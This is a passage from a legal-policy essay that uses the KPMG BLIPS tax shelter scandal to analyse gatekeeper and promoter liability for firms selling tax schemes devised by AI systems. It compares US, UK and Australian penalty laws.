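The shelters depended on banks willing to make the loans. Deutsche Bank took part in more than 50 BLIPS deals, with credit lines of up to $2.8 billion. The German bank HVB took part in more than 30, and NatWest in others. UBS had played a similar role in FLIP and OPIS. HVB earned about $5.5 million from BLIPS in under three months, on loans that carried almost no credit risk because the bank held the collateral.

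Bank staff knew the loans were for tax shelters. One HVB employee's handwritten outline described the client's 7 percent as payment for "tax sheltering". At Deutsche Bank, the tax department asked colleagues not to create an audit trail about the bank's tax affairs. A senior executive, John Ross, approved BLIPS on condition that the bank limit it to 25 customers and keep a low profile.

KPMG asked Deutsche Bank three times to confirm that the loan, with its huge premium, was consistent with industry standards, and the bank declined each time. This was the only case in which an outsider refused to supply a fact that the opinion needed. KPMG responded by changing the wording, and the final opinion said only that the bank's staff had approved the loan under the bank's own standards.

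In February 1998 an anonymous UBS employee tried to stop the earlier products by writing to management that the bank was selling an illegal tax evasion scheme. UBS suspended the trades for several months, investigated them and then resumed them.

### Finding buyers

In an internal presentation, KPMG told staff who sold BLIPS to look for clients willing to take an aggressive position. It rated the product's risk at about 10 on a scale of one to 10. KPMG marketed SC2 much more broadly. It searched its own database of confidential tax-return information for suitable companies in Florida, bought or obtained lists for other states, and had telemarketers in Indiana call thousands of companies. One partner complained that the firm seemed to want to sell SC2 to "virtually every S corp with a pulse". He thought such a campaign would attract the IRS, which would probably win at least in part.

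Salespeople had prepared answers for hesitant clients. If a client thought the deal was too good to be true, they could say that at least five specialist groups had reviewed it and that an outside law firm would give an opinion. They could also pretend that places were running out or that the product had been withdrawn. As a last resort, they could mention insurance against losing the tax benefits. Salespeople could therefore use the review process to sell the product without telling clients how the reviewers had argued.

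A KPMG partner argued that the possible penalties for not registering products with the IRS as tax shelters were small compared with the fees, and the firm never registered any.

### KPMG's defence

Jeffrey Eischeid, who had led the development and sale of BLIPS, presented KPMG's position at the Senate hearings in November 2003. According to Frontline's *KPMG's Senate Testimony*, he said that KPMG no longer sold such products and had since changed, that the products had been consistent with the law at the time, and that they had gone through thorough and sometimes heated review. He added that no court had ruled against any of them, and that the clients were wealthy and sophisticated, had their own advisers and had been told that the law was unclear.

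Some of this was fair. The law was complicated, no court had yet ruled on BLIPS, and an opinion of "more likely than not" allows for a substantial chance of failure. The IRS had also let some taxpayers keep part of the benefit they claimed. But the heated debate is poor evidence of careful review, because the people with the strongest objections dropped them without getting an answer on the central point, the chance of a profit.

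Senator Carl Levin asked Eischeid repeatedly whether KPMG had designed and marketed the products mainly to reduce tax. Eischeid answered that they were investment strategies with attractive tax features. Levin read out memos in which UBS, HVB, Deutsche Bank and others had described them as ways to produce tax losses. Eischeid could hardly agree, because the opinions depended on the products having a purpose other than reducing tax.

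The claim of reform had some support. Smith, by then head of the tax practice, testified that KPMG had abolished its marketing posts and given three officials a veto over new strategies. Rankin's *Tax shelters come under Senate's harsh scrutiny* reported that two other large firms also said they had stopped selling shelters, and that Ernst & Young had disbanded its shelter group. The Senate staff were unconvinced because KPMG still listed more than 500 active tax products in 2003. In January 2004 the firm put Eischeid on leave, moved Smith out of tax planning and announced the retirement of its deputy chairman, Jeffrey Stein, who had been second in command of the tax practice when it approved BLIPS. It continued to deny wrongdoing, Frontline reported.

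### What happened to the firms and the people

After earlier denials, KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over its tax shelters in August 2005 and agreed to pay $456 million. Prosecutors charged the firm with conspiracy but promised to drop the charge if it kept to the terms of a deferred prosecution agreement, which included giving up pre-packaged tax products. A judge dismissed the charge in January 2007.

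Prosecutors charged 19 individuals, most of them from KPMG. In *United States v. Stein*, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying its former employees' legal fees, which violated their right to counsel. He dismissed the charges against 13 defendants in 2007, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2008, so no jury decided whether they had committed a crime. The 13 included most of the senior people in the argument over BLIPS, among them Watson, who had been charged even though he had objected.

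Four others went to trial in 2008. The jury acquitted one former KPMG partner and convicted three men of tax evasion: Ruble, who wrote the law firm's opinions, and Robert Pfaff and John Larson, who had left KPMG to found Presidio. Their sentences ranged from six and a half to about ten years.

| Firm | Settlement | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Texas law firm | $76 million penalty in 2007; the firm closed | Paul Daugerdas, who led its shelter work, received 15 years in 2014 |
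| Deutsche Bank | $554 million in 2010, with an admission of criminal wrongdoing | |
| BDO Seidman | $50 million in 2012, with a deferred prosecution agreement | A jury acquitted its former chief executive at a retrial in 2013 |
| Ernst & Young | $123 million in 2013, with an agreement not to prosecute | A jury convicted four partners in 2009; an appeals court cleared two of them in 2012 for lack of evidence |

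The firms paid, in some cases more than a decade after the sales. Outcomes for individuals depended heavily on what prosecutors could prove each person knew and, in *Stein*, on the prosecutors' own conduct. The 13 dismissals did not establish that approving BLIPS was acceptable, and KPMG's admission did not prove wrongdoing by everyone who took part in the review.

### The tax bar's response

Tax lawyers designed shelters, moved to accounting firms to sell them and wrote opinions for them. Rostain's *Sheltering Lawyers* recounts that their professional associations nevertheless supported wider disclosure, higher penalties for buyers and a duty of care for lawyers who write shelter opinions. The Treasury adopted the duty of care in December 2004. One group even supported strict liability for abusive shelters. These positions are hard to explain if bar associations simply protect their members'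 income or the interests of their members' clients.

Rostain argues that elite tax lawyers were defending their authority. Their expertise is in doctrines such as economic substance, which judges developed to apply tax law according to its purpose. Shelters depend on literal readings of the law, so that expertise becomes less valuable as shelters spread. The reforms restored lawyers' role as guardians of the tax system, which helped their long-term standing but didn't bring in money right away. The tax bar's resistance to writing the economic substance doctrine into the tax code fits her account, since a fixed rule would leave less to expert judgment.

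An explanation based on status is hard to test, and some of the lawyers may have thought the shelters were wrong. Either way, legislators can expect useful help from a professional body in drafting rules, but they should not treat its public position as evidence of what its members do in private practice.

### From KPMG to an AI system

KPMG devised each product once and sold it many times, as the firm in the hypothetical example does with its 40 letters. One mistaken judgment about BLIPS therefore became 186 returns. The people and institutions that made the sales possible also leaned on one another to a remarkable degree:

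| Who went ahead | What they relied on |
|---|---|
| Wiesner, on the overall opinion | Colleagues' approval of their separate issues, and the signed statements |
| Watson and Rosenthal | Wiesner and Smith's view of economic substance |
| DeLap | The fact that the technical review was complete |
| HVB | KPMG's opinion |
| Deutsche Bank | Opinions from KPMG, Brown & Wood and its own outside lawyers |
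| Two pension funds that took part in SC2 | KPMG's reputation and its assurance that the deals were lawful |

An AI checker could easily become one more entry in the right-hand column, and it might be a weak one, because the models tested in 2025 often approved schemes that could not work. It would also assess only the facts it was given. Watson approved the written version, then changed his mind because of what he heard from Presidio in a meeting.

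AI would also increase the supply of ideas. In 2001 KPMG set its tax staff a target of 150 new product ideas, and turning one into a finished product could take six months or more. A language model can write 150 proposals in an afternoon. Lanning was impatient with the reviewers because they were the slow part of the process, and they would be even slower by comparison in a firm with unlimited proposals.

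The comparison does not extend to the designers. Pfaff and Larson brought the idea for BLIPS to KPMG, investigators could question Larson about it, and a jury could convict both men for their part in the shelters. If an AI system had proposed the same deal, two of the three convictions from the KPMG trial would have had no obvious equivalent.

Almost everything known about what KPMG's partners understood comes from specialists arguing with one another in writing, including in emails. A partner who checks an AI system's proposal alone has nobody to argue with, so may leave no such record.

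## Deciding whether the professional is the right person to hold liable

When an AI system devises a scheme, there is no human designer to convict. The clients who filed the incorrect returns are the obvious people to penalise, since they owed the tax. Holding the firm or the partner liable for a loss on someone else's return needs further justification, and most scholars who have argued for or against this liability use the idea of a gatekeeper.

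A gatekeeper is a third party, such as a lawyer or auditor, who can prevent a client's misconduct by withholding cooperation. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise such people for cooperating. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions he set, which in plainer words are these:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
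2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. A legal rule can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, including the friction that policing duties create in a gatekeeper's other relationships.

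### Testing the conditions on the partner who signs

Penalties on clients do little to deter tax shelters. The client in the hypothetical example pays $250,000 to save $3 million in tax. Before interest and legal costs, the purchase pays off on average unless the IRS has more than a 76 percent chance of auditing the return and winning, even with the ordinary 20 percent penalty. If an opinion letter removes the penalty, that threshold rises to 92 percent. If the IRS had a one-in-ten chance of auditing and winning, only a penalty above $24 million, or eight times the tax, would make the purchase lose money on average. Few legislatures would impose a penalty that large on someone who relied on an accountant.

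The letter therefore weakens the penalty that might have deterred the client. The Regulatory Review's *Erroneous Legal Advice as a Corporate Asset* describes a similar problem in company law. A Delaware company went private based on what a judge called a "sham" legal opinion, and the state's supreme court held that the company's founding documents let its managers rely on the opinion anyway. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that companies should get credit for consulting outside experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or at least some transparency. By the same reasoning, an opinion letter should protect a client only if its writer risks something by being wrong.

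A professional's main private reason to refuse bad business is to protect its reputation. In the standard account, an auditor with hundreds of clients would be foolish to risk its good name for one of them. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, argues that a reputation is an asset like any other, and a rational firm will use it up when that is more profitable than preserving it. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, collects from the literature further reasons why reputation is a weak restraint: outsiders often cannot tell that a gatekeeper has failed, one client's fees can outweigh the firm's wider reputation, and some firms attract business by being accommodating.

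These weaknesses are worse in tax. Investors lose money when an auditor misses a fraud, so they have a reason to care which auditor signed. A shelter client loses money only if the scheme fails, and until then an aggressive adviser looks like a good one. Clients can sue over a failed scheme, which gives the adviser some reason to be careful, but they won't sue over a bad scheme if the IRS never finds it.

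Reputation once seemed to restrain professionals more than it does now. According to Lavoie, most tax practitioners used to behave like gatekeepers whether or not they accepted a duty to do so, partly because a reputation for high standards helped them when they dealt with the tax authorities. The tax shelters of the 1970s and 1990s weakened that habit. The experience of securities lawyers suggests that professional discipline has not replaced it. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a US rule required these lawyers to report evidence of illegality to their client's executives. The Regulatory Review found that the securities regulator had never brought a case against a lawyer for breaking the rule.

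Kraakman's third condition, that the professional can reliably prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the client has, is the hardest to meet. US companies that sell shares to the public need an auditor, but US taxpayers may file without any professional's approval. A client turned away by one firm can try another, or file alone using a chatbot's plan. When Deutsche Bank would not confirm that the BLIPS loans met industry standards, KPMG reworded its opinion and carried on.

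A refusal still has some effect, because a client who files alone has no opinion letter and so has little protection from penalties. If every adviser faces the same liability, changing firms also becomes less useful. Suppose half of the 40 clients would give up if no firm would sign. The rule would then save $60 million of the $120 million in lost tax, which is substantial but well short of stopping the misconduct "reliably", as Kraakman required.

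The adviser also has to be able to spot the problem, as Mark Watson at KPMG did with BLIPS. A partner who leaves the checking to an AI may miss the problem, because the 2025 models approved many unworkable schemes.

The cost of detection per client falls as the firm sells the idea to more clients. Suppose a proper review takes 200 hours of specialists' time at $1,000 an hour. The total is $200,000, which for 40 clients is $5,000 each, or 2 percent of the fee. An adviser who uses an AI system to save a shopkeeper $4,000 could not afford five of those hours. A rule that required the same review in both cases would easily meet the fourth condition for a mass-sold shelter but fail it for everyday advice.

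Even when a case meets all four conditions, supporters of gatekeeper liability still have to show that adding it to the liability of the individuals and companies that did the wrong deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, Tuch thinks this is difficult, if not impossible, to show to the satisfaction of a cautious policymaker. He also points out that gatekeepers depend on payment from the clients they are supposed to monitor, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing harm.

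### When the gatekeeper is also the seller

Kraakman wrote about people who were "not the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct". Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, also notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. An auditor who charges the same fee for honest and dishonest accounts fits this description.

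The firm in the example does not. It earns its $10 million only if the scheme goes ahead. Each client keeps $2.75 million after paying the fee, so the firm gains more than any single client, but the 40 clients together gain far more.

Authorship is less clear, because the AI system wrote the plan. But the system did not turn the plan into a product, find 40 buyers or sign anything. KPMG was not a bystander merely because Pfaff and Larson had brought it the idea it sold, and a firm that builds a business on an AI system's idea has no better excuse.

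If the firm is a principal wrongdoer, the case against it is simpler. Kraakman's conditions are for deciding when to hold someone other than the wrongdoer liable, so a wrongdoer cannot escape liability by showing that one of them fails. For example, the firm could not plead that its clients would have bought the same scheme elsewhere, just as a seller of counterfeit medicine could not. Tuch's objection also loses its force, since he compares gatekeeping with direct forms of liability, which include liability for the firm's own sales. Fault may still matter, because a firm that misread the law in good faith has done something less serious than one that understood it.

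Some professionals who ratify a scheme are still gatekeepers in the ordinary sense. A practical test is whether they would have earned the same fee for rejecting it. A lawyer who is paid by the hour to review a scheme and is free to reject it passes this test. Brown & Wood fails because it earned a fee for each letter on products it was helping KPMG to market. Langenbucher notes that scholars now also use "gatekeeper" for people inside a company who can block a transaction, such as compliance officers. Under this broader usage, a firm can be a principal wrongdoer while the employee who reviewed its product is a gatekeeper. One deal may then involve several gatekeepers, and *Multiple Gatekeepers* examines that situation.

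### A contracted share or a capped policy

Deciding to hold the professional liable does not settle whether the government must also prove carelessness. Much of the debate concerns securities fraud, where many gatekeepers have a defence if they show that they investigated with due diligence. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy argued that this defence wastes money because gatekeepers pay for work whose main purpose is to support it, and then everyone pays for litigation about whether the work was good enough.

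The BLIPS review fits his complaint well. The clients' signed statements about profit made the file thicker, but the deal stayed the same.

Partnoy proposed to abolish the defence. When a company paid damages for securities fraud, its gatekeepers would owe a share of that sum however careful they had been. Each gatekeeper would agree on its share with the company in advance (10 percent, in his example) and publish it. The law would set a minimum, such as the gatekeeper's fee or a fixed percentage of the damages, between 1 and 5 percent. Investors could then read the published share as a sign of how far the gatekeeper was willing to back the company.

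The law professor John Coffee preferred to cap gatekeepers' liability. As Partnoy describes it, Coffee's proposal would make them insurers who paid at most some multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. Coffee thought this less likely to bankrupt them than a percentage of the damages. He also distrusted private bargaining, because the four remaining large audit firms might all settle on the legal minimum, investors might ignore the published share during a boom, and managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little to lose.

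Partnoy answered that smaller firms could use a higher share to compete with the Big Four and that a rule could be worth having even if it failed in a boom. He took the point about managers more seriously and gave it as the main reason for a legal minimum.

The order of the two proposals reverses when they are applied to the firm with 40 clients. In the table, "damages" means the unpaid tax that the IRS establishes, which is $3 million per client.

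| Rule | Firm pays if the IRS finds all 40 clients | Firm pays if it finds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnoy, 5 percent | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Partnoy, 10 percent | $12 million | $3 million |
| Coffee, capped at ten times the fee | $100 million | $25 million |

In a large securities fraud, investors' losses can be many times the auditor's fee, so a cap based on revenue protects the auditor. A tax shelter fee is a sizeable fraction of the harm, one twelfth in this case, so a cap of ten times the fee covers most of the harm. With a 5 percent share, the firm would still profit from its $10 million in fees even if the IRS found every client.

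The contractual part of Partnoy's plan also works poorly for tax advice. Investors can pay less for a company's stock if its auditor accepts only a small share of the liability. The treasury has no such choice, because it never agreed to the deal between adviser and client. If the adviser's payment went to the treasury on top of the client's tax, both the adviser and the client would want the adviser's share to be as low as possible. If the payment reduced the client's tax bill instead, it would insure the client, and KPMG's salespeople already used such insurance as a selling point. The adviser's share would therefore have an effect only if it were fixed by law.

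Legislators have been reluctant to adopt strict liability for gatekeepers. Langenbucher writes that neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the accounting frauds at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Both countries relied mainly on structural reform. The United States, for example, barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audited. The usual example of something close to strict liability is the rule for US underwriters, the banks that sell new securities to the public.

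### Who pays the surcharge

Hamdani (2003) pointed out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers who are held liable will raise their prices to cover the risk. If they cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones, they will charge everyone more, which drives away honest clients and keeps dishonest ones, an effect economists call adverse selection.

Suppose an adviser has 100 clients, of whom 10 are abusive, and each abusive client will cost the adviser $1 million in liability.

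1. The adviser expects to pay $10 million in all. It cannot tell the clients apart, so it adds $100,000 to every bill.
2. Each of the 90 honest clients gains $80,000 from the advice after paying the ordinary fee. The surcharge exceeds that gain, so all 90 leave, and together they lose $7.2 million in value.
3. The 10 abusive clients remain. The adviser now has to charge them $1 million each to cover the same $10 million.
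4. Abusive clients who expect to save $3 million stay. If they expected to save only $700,000, they would leave too, and the adviser would have no clients at all.

The outcome depends on the share of clients who are abusive. If it were below 8%, the surcharge would stay below $80,000 and the honest clients would remain.

Hamdani also recognised that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. Suppose the adviser spends $20,000 checking each client, catches eight of the ten abusive ones and turns them away. It then spreads $2 million in checking costs and $2 million in liability over the remaining 92 clients, or about $43,500 each, and the honest clients stay. With the same checking costs, the adviser would need to catch at least five abusive clients to keep the honest ones. Strict liability therefore does more harm where gatekeepers are bad at detecting abusive clients.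 Partnoy suggested that publishing each gatekeeper's share of the liability might also reduce adverse selection.

The warning has little force against a firm that sells tax shelters as products. KPMG knew which clients were using BLIPS because it had sold BLIPS to them, so it could have put the whole surcharge on that product without raising the price of an ordinary tax return. If the surcharge had made BLIPS unsellable, that would have been even better.

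Hamdani's problem arises again when an adviser uses an AI system across its ordinary practice. If 100 clients all want lawful advice and the system proposes an abusive plan for 10 of them, an adviser who cannot tell which 10 must spread the cost of liability over all 100, and some clients may go to a chatbot instead. The treasury would then lose the professional check on those clients' returns. The adviser can avoid this by reading the plans properly, which the liability is meant to encourage, but that review has to be affordable for small cases.

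### Whether the new case against strict liability reaches advisers

Langenbucher writes about a different group, the auditors, start-ups and official testing bodies that check whether companies' AI systems comply with the law. She concludes that strict liability would suit them even less than it suits financial gatekeepers, but her reasons apply only partly to a tax adviser.

Her first reason is that the rules are new and vague. Accountants broadly agree on what "materiality" means, but nobody has settled what makes an AI system fair or explainable. A certifier therefore cannot predict what a court will decide, which makes litigation and insurance expensive. This reason applies less to tax advisers, who have worked with graded standards of confidence for decades. By the time KPMG approved BLIPS, a court had already rejected a similar shelter. But the boundary between tax planning and abuse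 is still partly a matter of judgment, so her argument gives some support to an adviser with an untested plan for one client, and much less to a firm that sells 40 copies of an artificial loss.

She also argues that certifiers see too little of what they certify. A company may hire one to test its system for bias but give it only limited access to the model and the data. The public then reads the certificate as approval of the whole product. Such a certifier is not the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, so making it pay for everything is hard to defend. This objection does not apply to a firm that sells a tax scheme. The firm can see every step of the plan, and its letter addresses the exact result that later fails. It may not know how the AI system arrived at the plan, but it does not need to know that to judge whether the plan works under the law.

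Langenbucher illustrates the alternative, liability for fault, with the scandal over breast implants that the French manufacturer PIP filled with industrial silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP without inspecting it unannounced or checking its business records. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that TÜV had no general duty to do either, and left civil liability to national law. A German court then cleared TÜV, reasoning that it could rely on the documents PIP had supplied. French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. Partnoy's complaint that litigation is costly and uncertain seems fair here. But the German reasoning would not have helped KPMG much, since KPMG wrote the statements it later relied on.

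Another of her concerns does apply to tax advisers. Gatekeepers who fear strict liability may recommend more caution than the law requires. US tax law lets an adviser endorse a disclosed position with perhaps a one-in-five chance of success. If advisers had to pay whenever such a position failed, they would be penalized for about four in five of these permitted endorsements. Even at the "more likely than not" level, an adviser who judged the odds of every position correctly would still lose up to half of them. Strict liability can therefore sensibly cover only a defined class of abusive schemes, not every position that a court rejects.

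Instead of strict liability, Langenbucher wants certifiers to publish their methods and to meet accreditation and independence rules modelled on those for the EU's official testing bodies. Those bodies may not help design or market the AI systems they assess, or sell consultancy that could compromise their judgment. Her proposal would suit an outside reviewer, but a firm that takes a fee for each sale of a scheme would have to give up either reviewing the scheme or selling it.

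### Tax lawyers and their clients

Coffee left lawyers out of his strict liability scheme. Partnoy's 2001 plan covered law firms. He set lawyers aside in his reply to Coffee, but thought many of the arguments for strict liability applied to them too. The traditional reason for treating lawyers differently is their loyalty to the client. Lavoie quotes Lord Brougham, who told the House of Lords while defending Queen Caroline in the 1820s that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", the client, and must ignore the harm to everyone else. Some tax lawyers still deny that they owe any duty to the tax system.

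*Why I Believe Professor Kim Is Asking The Wrong Question About Gatekeepers*, a post on a California law blog, adds three practical objections. First, lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, and California's statute requires this "at every peril" to themselves. Second, a lawyer who acts as a gatekeeper may care more about pleasing the regulator than about fighting for the client. Third, someone would have to oversee the gatekeepers.

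Zealous advocacy fits the later audit or trial of a tax shelter much better than its sale. Brougham was defending a client against an accusation about the past. A lawyer who writes an opinion letter for a shelter is helping to bring about a future transaction, and no opponent or judge is present to challenge the lawyer's reasoning.

Confidentiality is a good objection to making lawyers report suspicious clients, which reveals a great deal, but not to making them decline to sign, which reveals nothing. Zittrain explains that Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who refuse to deal with wrongdoers. Tuch discusses a whistleblowing proposal under which gatekeepers would report suspicions to a regulator and gain immunity in return. He supports it, but warns that broad immunity would remove their reason to keep investigating, while narrow immunity would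 only add to their burdens. Tax lawyers would also face the confidentiality problem.

The worry is that advisers will try to please the regulator, which is much the same behaviour that Lavoie remembers fondly, when advisers protected their standing with the tax authorities. That behaviour helped clients with sound positions, because the authorities trusted the adviser. But a client with a correct but unpopular position might do worse, which is a reason for a court, not the IRS, to make the final decision on the law.

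Lavoie thinks clients and lawyers would also gain from stronger gatekeeping, since the government will otherwise impose harsher rules on them. He suggests, among other things, deliberately creating conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients in aggressive deals, so that each has a reason to distrust the other's enthusiasm. Holding the adviser liable would create such a conflict, but it might also make clients less candid, and an adviser who does not know the facts cannot give good advice.

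A blanket exemption for lawyers would shift work to law firms if accountants faced strict liability for the same kind of letter. Brown & Wood's letters on BLIPS were almost identical in many places to KPMG's.

### The objection from fairness

In *Beware of the Watchdog*, Alzola (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability can be morally objectionable even when its supporters justify it by its good results. He questions targeting intermediaries instead of the primary wrongdoers, and he expects bad side effects in accounting, including in how firms choose clients and what the public expects of an audit.

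A professional's objection to being held liable is strongest when they had no part in the wrong and little chance to discover it. Nobody should have to pay for another person's fraud merely because they have money and the fraudster has disappeared. An accountant can fairly object on this ground if they prepared a return from documents that a client had forged.

A firm that sells a tax scheme is the right party to hold liable, because the liability is for its own product and its own signed statement. The firm charged for signing and could have declined. An adviser who resells a colleague's idea is responsible for what they tell the client about it, and the same should be true when the idea comes from an AI system. Clients can still be liable for their own tax and penalties even if the firm is held liable.

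It is harder to decide whether reviewers inside the firm should be liable. Watson argued against BLIPS for months before he released it, and prosecutors charged him anyway. Strict personal liability would have treated him like a colleague who signed without reading. A fault standard would let a court consider what he knew, what he said and why he gave in. That is a good reason to reserve strict liability for the firm that collected the fees.

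## Defining who counts as a promoter or enabler

A regulator can penalise the firm only under a statute that covers it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia all penalise people who help others to use abusive tax schemes. In each country, selling a scheme can be enough to incur a penalty, but the laws differ on whether the seller must have had some reason to doubt the scheme. None of the laws mentions AI. The firm in the hypothetical example, which received $10 million in fees, could owe $5 million under US law, $10 million under UK law, and $30 million or more under Australian law.

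### The United States

Under section 6700 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Promoting abusive tax shelters, etc*, the government must prove that a person organised a plan, helped to organise it, or took part in selling it, directly or indirectly. It must also prove that the person made a false statement about the plan's tax benefits, or caused someone else to make one, while knowing or having reason to know that it was false. A valuation of more than double the correct figure also meets this second requirement, and the government doesn't have to prove that the person knew it was wrong.

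The firm in the example clearly sold a plan, and it told clients in opinion letters that the plan would probably work. The argument would be over whether the partner had reason to know otherwise.

Congress has changed the penalty for false statements three times since it created section 6700 in 1982. In the table, the firm has 40 sales and $10 million in fees.

| Period | Penalty | Firm in the example |
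|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | 10 percent of gross income from the scheme, or $1,000 if greater | $1 million |
| 1984–89 | 20 percent, or $1,000 if greater | $2 million |
| 1990–October 2004 | $1,000 for each sale and each arrangement organised, or the income from it if less | $80,000 at most |
| Since October 2004 | 50 percent of gross income | $5 million |

KPMG sold BLIPS under the version with the lowest penalty. With 186 buyers, its penalty could hardly have exceeded $372,000, while its fees were at least $53 million. The current version also covers income a promoter earns from a shelter after setting it up, according to IRS advice to its staff in *Calculation of Penalties Under Section 6700* (2021).

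Section 6701 covers anyone who helps with or advises on part of a tax return, or another tax document, knowing that it would understate someone else's tax. "Reason to know" is not enough, so a partner who sincerely believed the AI system's analysis would not be covered. The penalty is also small, at $1,000 per document, or $10,000 if the taxpayer is a corporation. It is limited to one penalty per taxpayer per tax period, so 40 individual clients would mean $40,000. The IRS cannot penalize a person under both section 6700 and section 6701 for the same document, so it has little reason to use section 6701 against the firm when section 6700 is available.

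Managers are liable under section 6701 if they order a subordinate to do the work, or know about it and do not try to stop it. But a subordinate has to be a person, so a manager who has an AI system draft the document has no subordinate in this sense and could be liable only for helping to prepare it.

Section 6694 penalises return preparers, including some who never sign a return. Treasury regulations generally treat advisers as preparers only when they advise on events that have already happened. An opinion letter that persuades a client to buy a scheme comes before the transaction, so the partner who wrote it may not be a preparer. The accountant who later puts the loss on the client's return is a preparer, and risks the penalty for taking an unreasonable position.

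The IRS can impose the section 6700 penalty itself, without waiting for a court to reject any client's return. If the promoter contests it, the government has the burden of proof. Section 7408 provides a faster remedy, allowing the government to ask a federal court to order a promoter to stop. The government has to show that the promoter did something punishable under provisions such as sections 6700 and 6701, and that an order is appropriate to prevent a repeat. The order would stop the firm from selling the strategy, but another firm could still get it from the same model.

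### The United Kingdom

In British law, an enabler's liability depends first on the tax scheme itself rather than on what someone said about it. Schedule 16 to the *Finance (No. 2) Act 2017* makes everyone who enabled an abusive tax arrangement liable to a penalty once the tax authority, HMRC, has defeated it. An arrangement is abusive if using it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules. HMRC and the courts must consider whether the arrangement's result fits the policy behind those rules, whether its steps are contrived and whether it exploits a shortcoming in the law.

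This wording suits AI-generated loopholes better than section 6700 does. Under it, a scheme may be abusive because it defeats a rule's purpose, even if it follows the letter of the rule and its sellers describe it accurately. One listed warning sign, a tax loss much larger than the economic loss, fits the Ervins' trade well.

The schedule as enacted has five kinds of enabler:

| Enabler | What the person did | Knowledge required |
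|---|---|---|
| Designer | Was "to any extent responsible" for the design, in the course of business | None, unless the person's only part was to give advice |
| Manager | Helped to organise or run the arrangement in the course of business | Knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that it was abusive |
| Marketer | Made the plan available to the client, or passed on information about it so that the client would join, in the course of business | None |
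| Enabling participant | Entered into a transaction that the scheme needed | Same as for a manager |
| Financial enabler | Supplied a loan or other financial product in the course of business | Knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that its purpose was an abusive scheme |

The banks that financed BLIPS would fit the last description. Section 6700 would have been hard to apply to Deutsche Bank because it lent the money but refused to make the statement KPMG wanted.

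An enabler's penalty equals everything it received for its part. HMRC must subtract other penalties for the same conduct and may reduce the amount or cancel it. A marketer can count as an enabler without knowing of any flaw, so the firm in the example could lose its whole $10 million even if nobody there had reason to suspect one. This law is the closest of the three to strict liability for the seller.

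The penalty process is also slow because, when many clients use substantially the same scheme, HMRC generally cannot assess a penalty until it reasonably believes it has defeated more than half of those clients' arrangements. With 40 clients, it needs 21 defeats, and the penalty at that point would be $5.25 million. HMRC also needs the panel that advises on the UK's general anti-abuse rule to give an opinion on the scheme or an equivalent one. The schedule covers only arrangements that clients entered into on or after 16 November 2017, according to HMRC's *Interaction of the Code with other measures*.

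Stop notices partly make up for the delay. HMRC can order a suspected promoter to stop selling a specified scheme without first defeating the scheme, and disobeying such an order has been a crime since 2024. In 2025 the government proposed notices that would bind anyone promoting a described scheme, and others that would make businesses stop supplying promoters. The Finance Bill for 2025–26 included similar measures. Supplier notices could matter for AI because HMRC could use one to cut off a promoter's software without showing that the software company was itself a promoter.

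### Australia

Division 290 of Australia's Taxation Administration Act prohibits conduct that makes anyone a promoter of a "tax exploitation scheme". A promoter markets the scheme or otherwise encourages interest in it, has a substantial role in doing so, and benefits from it, either directly or through an associate. Giving advice alone does not make someone a promoter.

A scheme is normally covered if its main purpose is a tax benefit and it is not "reasonably arguable" that the law allows that benefit. A position is reasonably arguable if it is about as likely to be right as wrong. Many positions with a "reasonable basis" in the United States would fail this test. Courts must also consider the tax commissioner's power to cancel benefits under anti-avoidance rules, so a scheme that satisfies only the wording of the law may not be reasonably arguable.

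The current penalties follow a scandal at the accounting firm PwC, where partners used confidential information about planned tax laws to win business from multinational companies. When it opened a review of the promoter laws, the Australian Treasury (2024) said that the scandal had exposed gaps in them. Amendments in the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Tax Accountability and Fairness) Act 2024* (2024) raised the maximum for a company to the greatest of three amounts:

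- 50,000 penalty units, the unit in which Australian law expresses fines;
- three times the benefits that the company and its associates received from the scheme;
- 10 percent of annual turnover, up to 2.5 million penalty units.

A penalty unit has been worth A$364 since July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). The first amount is therefore A$18.2 million, and the ceiling on the third is A$910 million. If the fees in the example were in Australian dollars, the firm's maximum would be A$30 million, or more if its turnover exceeded A$300 million.

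In *Changes to promoter penalty laws* (2024), the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) describes a penalty increase from A$7.8 million to A$780 million, which compares the old fixed amount with the new ceiling. The old law also allowed a penalty of twice the promoter's fees, so the firm in the example already faced up to A$20 million. The increase matters most for a very large firm that earned little from a scheme.

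The ATO must apply to the Federal Court, which decides liability and the amount of the penalty. The ATO has six years from the last act of promotion to apply, or unlimited time if the scheme involves tax evasion. According to the ATO's *Promoter penalty laws*, the rules apply even if a scheme has only one client or nobody has used it yet. The ATO can also ask for an injunction or accept a binding promise to stop. If the promoter is a partnership, every partner is liable for the whole penalty.

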